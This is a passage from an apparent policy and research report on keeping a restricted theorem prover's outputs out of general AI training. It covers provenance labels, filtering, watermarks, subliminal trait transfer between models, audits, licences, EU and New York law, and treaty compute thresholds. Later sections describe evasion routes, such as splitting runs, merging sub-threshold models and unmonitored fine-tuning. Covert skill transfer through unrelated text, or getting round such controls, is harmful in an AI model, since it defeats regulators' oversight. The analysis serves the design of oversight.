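In one of Denning's examples, the classes are sets of record types, such as medical and financial. An object made by combining two others gets the union of their sets, so a file made from medical and financial records can only go somewhere cleared for both. The classes form a lattice, so any two have a smallest class that covers both.

A hold needs only one label, P, for anything derived from the restricted prover. If we treat a model as something computed from its training data, the model takes the label too, and so does everything it writes. Here is a small pipeline:

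| Step | What happens | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prover writes a proof | P |
| 2 | An unlabelled general model rewrites the proof as an explanation | P |
| 3 | An editor puts the explanation into a textbook with 99 chapters by people | P |
| 4 | A small model trains on the textbook to recognise good mathematical writing | P |
| 5 | The small model chooses which human-written web pages a new general model will train on | P |

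The pages chosen at step 5 contain nothing that the prover wrote, but the choice depends on a model that learned from the prover. Denning calls a similar case an implicit flow. For example, when b starts out nonzero and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b.

The rule is consistent, but if labels are permanent, the hold could eventually forbid training on nearly all new text. Training on one labelled chapter is enough to label a model, and a popular model's answers, code and edits, which would also carry P, end up all over the web.

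Someone therefore needs the power to remove labels, a step security researchers call declassification. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) treats it as a common kind of label update. Declassification is simple when an owner decides to make a private file public, but the grounds for it are much less clear under a hold. A regulator could remove the label when prover text makes up less than a millionth of a document collection, but a developer could then spread the same proofs over many collections. The regulator could instead require tests showing that the data doesn't improve a model, but these would be slow and could miss gains in untested fields. In either case, the developer that wants the data shouldn't make the decision.

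Another option is to confine labelled data to one part of a model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) aims to make each output depend only on training data the user may access. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a small extra module for each restricted subject, and an operator can switch off each module. In their main experiment, the shared core still learned from about half of the restricted batches, so under Denning's rule it would carry the label as well.

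### Filtering by source and by content

Labels only help with data that someone labelled. For everything else, a developer has to filter.

A source filter removes everything that comes from listed places, such as a specialist prover's repository. It takes little compute and rarely removes the wrong text, but it misses prover outputs that have been tidied and copied into a shared library. The developer can also search for passages that match the prover's published files, which catches copies but not rewritten explanations.

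A classifier works from the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and the other 92% or so of pretraining documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model classified the flagged documents by their meaning. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

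A classifier could easily recognise Lean code, but it would have trouble telling whether a prover or a person wrote it, especially after a volunteer had tidied it. Removing all Lean would avoid that problem but would also discard the human-written proofs. It would still leave the explanations in ordinary language, which look like any other mathematical writing and are probably better training material.

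Even a very good filter can let through a lot of specialist output when the crawl is large. If a crawl contains 10 billion tokens of specialist output and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 million remain. That is enough for 100,000 proofs of 1,000 tokens each, or 10,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each. Ren and colleagues got large gains from a quarter as many traces in concentrated training. But in a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, the leaked material would make up one token in 100,000 and might have little effect.

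A second filter that also catches 99% would probably leave more than 1 million tokens, since both filters would tend to miss the rewritten explanations. It would leave only 1 million if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's.

If the filter also wrongly removes 1% of ordinary text, the developer loses about 100 billion tokens of it, ten for every specialist token caught. Most of the lost text would be on subjects close to the specialist's. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that strict filtering of biology led to a 67% compute penalty, a measure of lost training effort, on knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, compared with 7% for a weaker filter.

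### Facts, skills and what filtering removes

Filtering has worked well for facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each answer separately, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. They were also substantially resistant to relearning the subject, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

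Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by cutting individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on frontier models. Cutting tokens would also suit specialist outputs, since an otherwise human-written page may include a few lines of Lean from a prover.

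A skill is probably harder to remove than facts. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small set of documents, while careful reasoning appears in mathematics, code, law and ordinary argument. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge but badly for general tendencies such as toxicity. They didn't test a skill like theorem proving, which seems to fall somewhere between the two.

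A model can learn most of what it needs to predict removed material from similar material left in its training data. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics. A model that had never seen a story about a deadline predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that was 65% of the way through training.

Roland and colleagues also removed Lisp, a programming language, from the training data of larger models. This made the models worse at predicting Lisp code, but their data still included code in other languages, so the experiment tested removing one notation more than removing programming skill. Likewise, a general model trained without any Lean could still learn to reason from the remaining mathematics. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues mathematically that after complete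 filtering, a model contains no information about the particular examples removed, but can still learn the same task from the remaining data.

However, a hold has a narrower goal than these experiments did. It only has to keep the general model from gaining anything from the specialist, so the model may still be able to prove theorems. The filter hasn't failed if the model knows a method it could have learned from ordinary mathematics. The proofs that matter are those containing methods found nowhere else, and these methods may behave more like facts, at least until people start writing about them.

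Missing labels are a bigger problem. When Roland and colleagues labelled only part of the restricted data, filtering removed far less ability than their modules did. A developer whose records had a gap at step 2 of the proof's journey would also have incomplete labels.

Filtering training data also doesn't control what a model reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. A general model with web search could similarly use a prover's published proof.

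### Watermarks that survive training

If specialist text gets past the filter, the specialist's owner may be able to detect it afterwards. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a version developed at Meta. A secret key and the last few tokens give every possible next token a number R between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The system then picks the token with the largest value of:

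R^(1/p)

where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and their numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The values are 0.09 and 0.81, so the system picks the second. Now suppose the first token has a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. The values become about 0.30 and 0.00003, and the system picks the first despite its lower number. Over many keys, each token still appears as often as the model intended.

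To detect the mark, someone with the key recomputes the numbers and adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages more, by at least 0.645 times the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the 99-to-1 choice has 0.056. For the total to be four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, a detector would need up to about 80 tokens of the first kind or up to about 12,000 of the second.

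A student can pick up the pattern from its teacher's text. Sander and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter student on 2,352 marked reasoning traces in mathematics, which raised its score on school word problems from 64.5% to 79.9%. They then showed the student the traces and recorded which token it predicted at each point. It favoured tokens with high numbers, and the probability of so strong a preference arising by chance was about 10⁻¹¹⁰.

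Formal text has less room for a watermark than reasoning traces, where a model can phrase a thought in many ways. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) gives the example of the Python phrase "import numpy as", after which the next token is almost certainly "np", with an entropy of 0.048. A Lean proof has many such places, since theorem names must be exact and brackets must match. The prover can still choose between methods, the order of some steps and the names of variables, but volunteers change these when they tidy a proof. Gu and colleagues' tool for shortening proofs would probably destroy most of the watermark.

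*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that an earlier scheme could watermark very predictable text if a large enough block stayed completely unchanged. The paper's goal is a watermark that also survives editing.

A different approach may leave a more detectable signal in formal text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a stand-in for the student model to work out which tokens would leave the clearest trace after training, then has the teacher favour them. Xu and Robey report stronger detection than earlier methods on mathematics, conversation and short Python programs, even without knowing the student's architecture. However, Python programs allow more freedom in the choice of tokens than many Lean proofs do.

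Dilution also limits detection. Sander and colleagues trained their student on marked traces alone, but *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that detection depends partly on the share of marked text in the training data. A test that works after fine-tuning could fail when marked proofs make up one token in 100,000. If another model has rewritten the proofs in its own words, little of the original pattern is likely to survive.

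### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering by content alone relies on the assumption that a text can't teach a skill it doesn't show. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception, called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones.

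Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills can pass between models in the same way as a preference for owls. Unlike that preference, a transferred skill matters when a developer is trying to keep specialist outputs out of general training. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in a list of words. They then had it answer general instructions and removed anything related to letters or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. A fresh copy trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and reached 59.8% with a different training setup. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, scored 26.6%.

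Dubiński and colleagues used the same kind of answers to train a student with a different base, Nemotron. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when it was trained on the task directly, so the hidden transfer failed for some reason other than an inability to learn the task.

The original model could already count letters a little. Dubiński and colleagues also tried a new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. The student learned part of it, but only when it trained on the teacher's token probabilities. It learned just the format of the answers when it trained on the text alone. Training on published text may therefore strengthen an existing skill more easily than it creates a new one.

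Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and that it usually disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it when training all the parameters of a small model.

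They also found that the teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for a particular animal, then counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
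| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

These were small models and simple preferences, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's language got worse. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the larger OLMo and Qwen models. A shared base still seems to matter a great deal when the student learns from text, but it may matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang, Anand and Paulo saw the preference transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

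The risk of a prover's skill leaking into a general model is greatest when a company trains the prover from that model and then fine-tunes the same model on the prover's text. A filter that removes proofs would let through the prover's emails, summaries and answers about cooking, any of which could carry some of its skill. The company would have to exclude everything the prover wrote, which requires recording which model produced each text. The risk is much lower with an outside prover built on a different base model.

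Developers may eventually be able to screen for hidden traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that lets developers find and block these traits without knowing in advance what they are. It has worked on one seven-billion-parameter model, and it assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks.

### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor checking a general model can't just search the finished training set for Lean. The checks above call for several kinds of access:

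- **A list of the data.** It should cover pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the source and a digital fingerprint of each item. For text written by a model, it should name the model, its base and the documents it was given. It should also include rewards and any models that selected data.
- **Proof that the list is complete.** With saved versions of the model from during training, the auditor could rerun a short stretch on the listed data and check that the result matches.
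- **The filter and what it let through.** The auditor needs its settings, samples of accepted and rejected text, and a set of known specialist outputs to test it on.
- **The model's predictions.** *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) sets out a test that feeds marked text to a suspect model and checks its predicted tokens against the secret pattern. The specialist's owner would have to give the auditor the marked text and the key. The developer shouldn't have the key, because it could use it to find and remove marked text.

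The auditor could also test the whole route by publishing 1,000 new proofs on sites a crawler visits and looking for them in the next training set. A filter that catches 99% would let through about ten. If none appeared, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such proofs get through. The auditor should tidy some of the test proofs by hand and rewrite others as explanations, since a filter that stops every exact copy may miss most altered versions.

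Most of this material is commercially sensitive, so a developer is unlikely to hand it over voluntarily. The next section covers what the law requires developers to disclose. Even full access would leave a gap at step 2 of the proof's journey. If the developer's records correctly list a volunteer's library as the source of a page, only the prover's owner can tell the auditor that a prover wrote it.

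## How contracts, laws and proposed treaties treat this data flow

The owner of a specialist model can require users to agree not to train on its outputs before giving them access to any. Google does this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. Its terms are a useful precedent for anyone writing a licence for a theorem prover's proofs.

### AlphaFold's terms

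Researchers can use AlphaFold 3 through the free AlphaFold Server website, or ask Google for the model's parameters and run it themselves. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, forbids using the output to train models for biomolecular structure prediction "similar to AlphaFold 3". It also forbids all commercial use of the output, including research on behalf of companies. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, lists the same training ban for the website, and a ban on using the output in docking or screening tools, which help researchers search for drugs.

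The ban on training with AlphaFold's predictions covers only similar structure predictors, so a university could probably train a general language model on written descriptions of those predictions without breaking it. A company that sells a general model would break the ban on commercial use if it did the same, but only because it is a business. A non-profit laboratory with an equally capable model could train it this way.

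This training ban is almost the reverse of what a hold on general capability would require. It forbids using a specialist model's outputs to train a similar specialist, which a hold would allow, and permits using them to train a general-purpose model, which a hold would forbid. Google presumably wrote the ban to keep others from copying AlphaFold cheaply.

Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* are broader. They forbid training any machine-learning model on the output of AlphaGenome, a specialist that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, unless the terms expressly permit it. They also define a model as a "derivative" of AlphaGenome if someone made it by transferring patterns from AlphaGenome's output, so the restrictions apply to the student model as well as the data.

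A prover's owner could copy this broader ban, but the ban would also stop an alignment group from training a small proof-checking tool without permission. A licence written for a hold could instead forbid only the training of general models. It would then have to define a general model, which is difficult because so many specialist models contain one.

An owner can also put different parts of a release under different terms. Google DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 3's source code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also used for its October proofs, but restricts use of the model's parameters and output. A prover's owner could similarly let anyone use the finished proofs but restrict the reasoning traces, which are probably more useful for training other models.

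### How Google would find a breach

Each copy of AlphaFold 3's parameters contains a unique identifier linked to one request, so Google can trace a leaked copy to whoever requested it. Google may also keep records of requests and downloads to investigate violations. But the request form mentions no identifier in the predictions, which users may publish and adapt. To catch a developer training a model on these predictions, Google would probably need a whistleblower, access to the training data or a tracing method such as a watermark.

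The terms are also meant to keep applying when people share the predictions. AlphaFold Server supplies a file of terms with its results, according to EMBL-EBI, and people who share altered predictions must say what they changed and that Google's terms still apply. The *Terms and Conditions* of CAMEO, a third-party site that compares structure predictors, state that AlphaFold 3's predictions remain subject to Google's output terms.

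The terms work as long as everyone passes them on. A contract generally binds only the people who accept it, and copyright may not protect a list of atomic positions that a machine calculated. If a user posts predictions without the terms and a web crawler collects them, Google may have a claim against the user but only a weak one against a developer who trains on the predictions.

### The European Union's disclosure rules

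Unlike a contract, a law can bind developers who never agreed to it. The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of the training content. The summary is mainly meant to provide transparency and help copyright holders enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum it must include.

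According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must describe data sources including public and private datasets, text scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* defines synthetic data as data created to train the model on another model's outputs, which includes AI feedback in reinforcement learning but not the use of AI to clean or enrich data.

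Whether the summary would reveal a prover's contribution therefore depends on how that contribution reached the general model:

| How the developer uses the prover | Where it would probably appear |
|---|---|
| Runs the prover to write proofs for training | Synthetic data |
| Has the prover grade the general model's attempts | Synthetic data, as AI feedback |
| Downloads a public library of its proofs | Public datasets |
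| Collects its proofs with a web crawler | Scraped data |
| Has another model rewrite its published proofs as explanations | Unclear, since the developer could call this enriching data |

In the third and fourth cases, a reader of the summary might not learn that a prover wrote the proofs. A developer who used only Lean to grade attempts would probably not have to report this grading as AI feedback either, because Lean is not an AI model.

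Under the template, a company that made its model by modifying another must also name that model and link to its summary where one exists (European Commission, 2025). This would help an auditor find out whether a general model and a prover share a base model, which affects how easily skills transfer between them. But the Commission limited the detail required in parts of the template to protect trade secrets. None of these rules prohibits a company from training on a specialist model's output.

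### Counting the computing behind synthetic data

The EU also uses training computation to decide which models its rules cover. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this is not an absolute rule. A large Lean prover might exceed the compute threshold and still be too narrow to count.

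PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must include the computation they spend on generating synthetic data. This is a sensible way to stop a company from moving most of its effort out of training and into data generation, but it would rarely matter for proofs. Suppose a developer runs a prover with 32 billion parameters on a million problems, with 100 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is:

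2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6.4 × 10²² FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Solving the million problems would take less than 1% of that computation, even if the proofs were better than anything a general model could write. A developer who downloads someone else's proofs usually can't know how much computation produced them.

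Companies that break the EU's rules for general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to PPC Land, the EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026. Those powers could help a regulator get an honest account of a model's training data, but under current law it could not object to the proofs in that data.

### New York's short-lived distillation clause

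New York included distillation in a statute but removed it before the law took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

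That definition fits a company making a cheap copy of its best model. A prover that teaches a general model would fall outside it for several reasons:

- The prover is usually smaller than the general model.
- The two have very different abilities.
- Few provers would cost $100 million to train.
- If the prover only grades the student's attempts, the training is reinforcement learning and probably not supervised learning.

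Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment to New York's law dropped both the distillation clause and the cost tests. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A prover built only for Lean would not qualify because it is neither designed for general output nor adaptable to many tasks.

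A general model above the threshold is covered whether or not it learned from a prover. Its developer must publish a transparency report when deploying a substantially modified version, so training on a prover's output could trigger a new report. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. But these larger companies set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and the report doesn't have to describe the training data.

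The New York law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with the original training, toward a model's total computation. This would be useful in a hold because a developer couldn't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the law doesn't explicitly include the computation used to generate data.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict training itself. It sets these limits:

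| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |

To get a training run approved, a developer would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site. They would also check that the code used only techniques from an approved list.

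The draft does not restrict research on specific applications, such as scientific discovery, as long as it doesn't push general abilities toward superintelligence. The technical body could also allow particular activities to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft's examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a theorem prover for alignment research seems a reasonable candidate.

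These exceptions closely resemble the hold considered here, and they create the same leak. They govern how a specialist may be trained and studied, but not who may train on its output.

The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include data curation and data generation, but the article that restricts research doesn't use this phrase. That article restricts improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems if the improvements would significantly raise the systems' capabilities or greatly reduce the computation they need. A new technique for turning Lean proofs into good training data could fall under that rule. A developer who used a known technique on a new collection of proofs probably wouldn't be improving any method, even if the model improved a great deal.

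A version of Article VIII on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. It does use the defined phrase, restricts any improvement to those methods that would raise capability or efficiency, and has no exception for specific applications. That wording would cover more work on data generation, but it still restricts research into methods, not the use of a particular collection of proofs.

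### How much training fits below the threshold

We can estimate how much specialist output a developer could use without any inspection. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, roughly 2 to process the text and 4 to work out how the parameters should change:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of proofs and explanations, this gives:

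6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about a sixth of the level at which inspection begins. The table applies the same formula to other amounts of data.

| Training data for a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, eight passes | 1.6 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 million proofs of 8,192 tokens, one pass | 16.4 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
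| Enough to require approval | 24 billion | 10²² |
| Enough to reach the ban on further training | 238 billion | 10²³ |

The first row uses the same number of traces and passes as the training that improved Ren and colleagues' student in several fields. The second is about the size of the enlarged *Pythagoras-Prover* collection if every item were the maximum allowed length. Both would fall below the threshold. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, could train on even more text without crossing it.

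Reinforcement learning with a specialist as the verifier would also fit under 10²² FLOP. The student has to generate its attempts as well as learn from them, so training takes closer to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A 70-billion-parameter student could still make about 1.8 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each before reaching that limit.

The draft's hardware limits would help in some cases. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI processor, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so the run on 4 billion tokens would take about 30 hours. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model. The 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes, so the run would just about fit on unmonitored hardware.

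A developer would need a monitored facility to train a model ten times larger, unless it trained only a small add-on. Inspectors there would watch how the chips were used and could notice the training. But if the run stayed below 10²² FLOP, the developer would not need approval or have to hand over its training data.

Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ FLOP would bring the 4-billion-token run under inspection. It would also cover any run that kept 16 H100s busy for about 18 hours, including many university projects. Requiring inspectors from two foreign governments to attend every such run seems impractical. A less burdensome rule could require developers to register small runs on existing large models and list the data, with inspections of a random sample.

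### Repeated small runs

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the same model on 4 billion new tokens every month. After a year, the twelve runs total about 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the level at which a single run would need approval. After five years, they total 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the draft would ban a single run of further training.

The draft's limits apply to each training run. Its definition of a run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so inspectors could argue that a planned series of updates is one run. But neither the definitions nor the article on training includes a rule for adding up separate runs. The draft also restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds. That restriction might cover a developer who deliberately splits up one large run, but monthly updates have an obvious innocent purpose.

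New York's approach would close part of this gap if the treaty counted only training done after it took effect. Counting a model's original training would permanently bar further training of the 50 to 100 existing models that Scher and colleagues place above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under a treaty that limits training computation, a merged model's total would also have to include the computation spent on all its parts. Otherwise, a developer could train ten copies of a model separately, each just below 10²² FLOP, and average their parameters, as Chang and colleagues did with their specialists. Analysts who study treaty evasion have described a similar scenario, in which a laboratory trains several models below the limit, passes a basic audit and then merges them into a much more capable one.

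Even if a training run is large enough for inspection, inspectors might not flag it. They would see the proofs in the training data, and either government could refuse approval. But the draft sets no limit on specialist output and includes no instruction to look for it.

### Banning AI systems that improve other AI systems

Another proposal, for a 20-year halt to superintelligence, would require licences for large models and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read literally, the ban would prohibit using a prover's proofs to improve a general model, however little computation the training took, so it would cover the small training runs that the MIRI draft does not restrict.

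One critic of this proposal objected that the ban would address few additional dangers, or address them badly, and that it would be too unpopular to implement, or too weak to be useful if softened. Supporters replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation, and not ordinary software written by people. Another reader pointed out that this still covers nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

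The objection that these practices are already widespread is convincing. AI systems already filter training data, grade answers and write much of the code that developers use to build new models. A literal ban would forbid all of that, along with the merging of specialist models that several companies now rely on. A softer version might ban only systems whose purpose is to improve other AI systems. That would not cover a theorem prover, whose purpose is to prove theorems, but its proofs could still end up in a general model's training data.

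The claim that the ban adds little is less convincing for distillation from specialist models, because compute thresholds miss it almost entirely. A narrower rule could avoid some of the ban's drawbacks by forbidding developers to train general models on the output of listed specialist models. Inspectors would still have to recognise that output, even after it had been rewritten.

### The cost of monitoring a selective pause

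Supporters of a selective pause admit that it would be much harder to enforce than a halt to large computing projects. A regulator can find large data centres by their size and power use. It would have to continuously monitor which datasets and practice tasks go into every large training run to allow training on biology and mathematics but not on AI research.

Supporters also think a selective pause would be easier to enforce. AI companies could keep selling products and improving them in most fields, so they would have less reason to cheat than if the rules destroyed their business.

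That incentive might not stop specialist skills from leaking into general models. A company could make its general product more attractive by adding a better prover's skills, and its managers might sincerely see this as progress in mathematics, which the pause permits. A regulator that monitored only large runs would also miss the fine-tuning described above. It would need to monitor small runs on large models, which are likely to be much more numerous.

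### What a rule could regulate

Drafters of a hold must choose where to apply their rule. Regulating the specialist models is simplest, because there may be only a few important ones and their owners will want permission to continue. A government could make that permission conditional on keeping logs and limiting what the owner releases. The main weakness is that a prover can be harmless on its own and still produce excellent training data, so checking that it is narrow doesn't show what another model could learn from it.

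Google's terms regulate the output. Regulating the output follows the data more closely and lets the owner distinguish a verdict from a full reasoning trace. But the rule becomes hard to apply once several parties have passed the output on and its label has been lost, and it doesn't affect proofs the owner released freely before the hold began.

If a rule applies to training runs, inspectors can measure computation without deciding what counts as a specialist or tracing every document. But computation is a poor measure of what a model learns. A model might learn more from a few billion tokens of excellent proofs than from a hundred billion tokens of ordinary web text, even though training on the proofs uses far less computation.

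The remaining option is to limit what the general model can do, whatever it trained on. This best fits the purpose of a hold, and it would also catch gains from sources that nobody had thought to restrict. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Tests can show that a model is too capable only after it has been built.

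This delay may matter less for fine-tuning. A developer could test the model before and after training on a specialist's proofs, and delete the new version if it had improved too much in a restricted field. The tests would have to cover many fields separately. They would also depend on developers reporting every new version, but someone who had downloaded an open model could fine-tune it on 16 chips without telling anyone.
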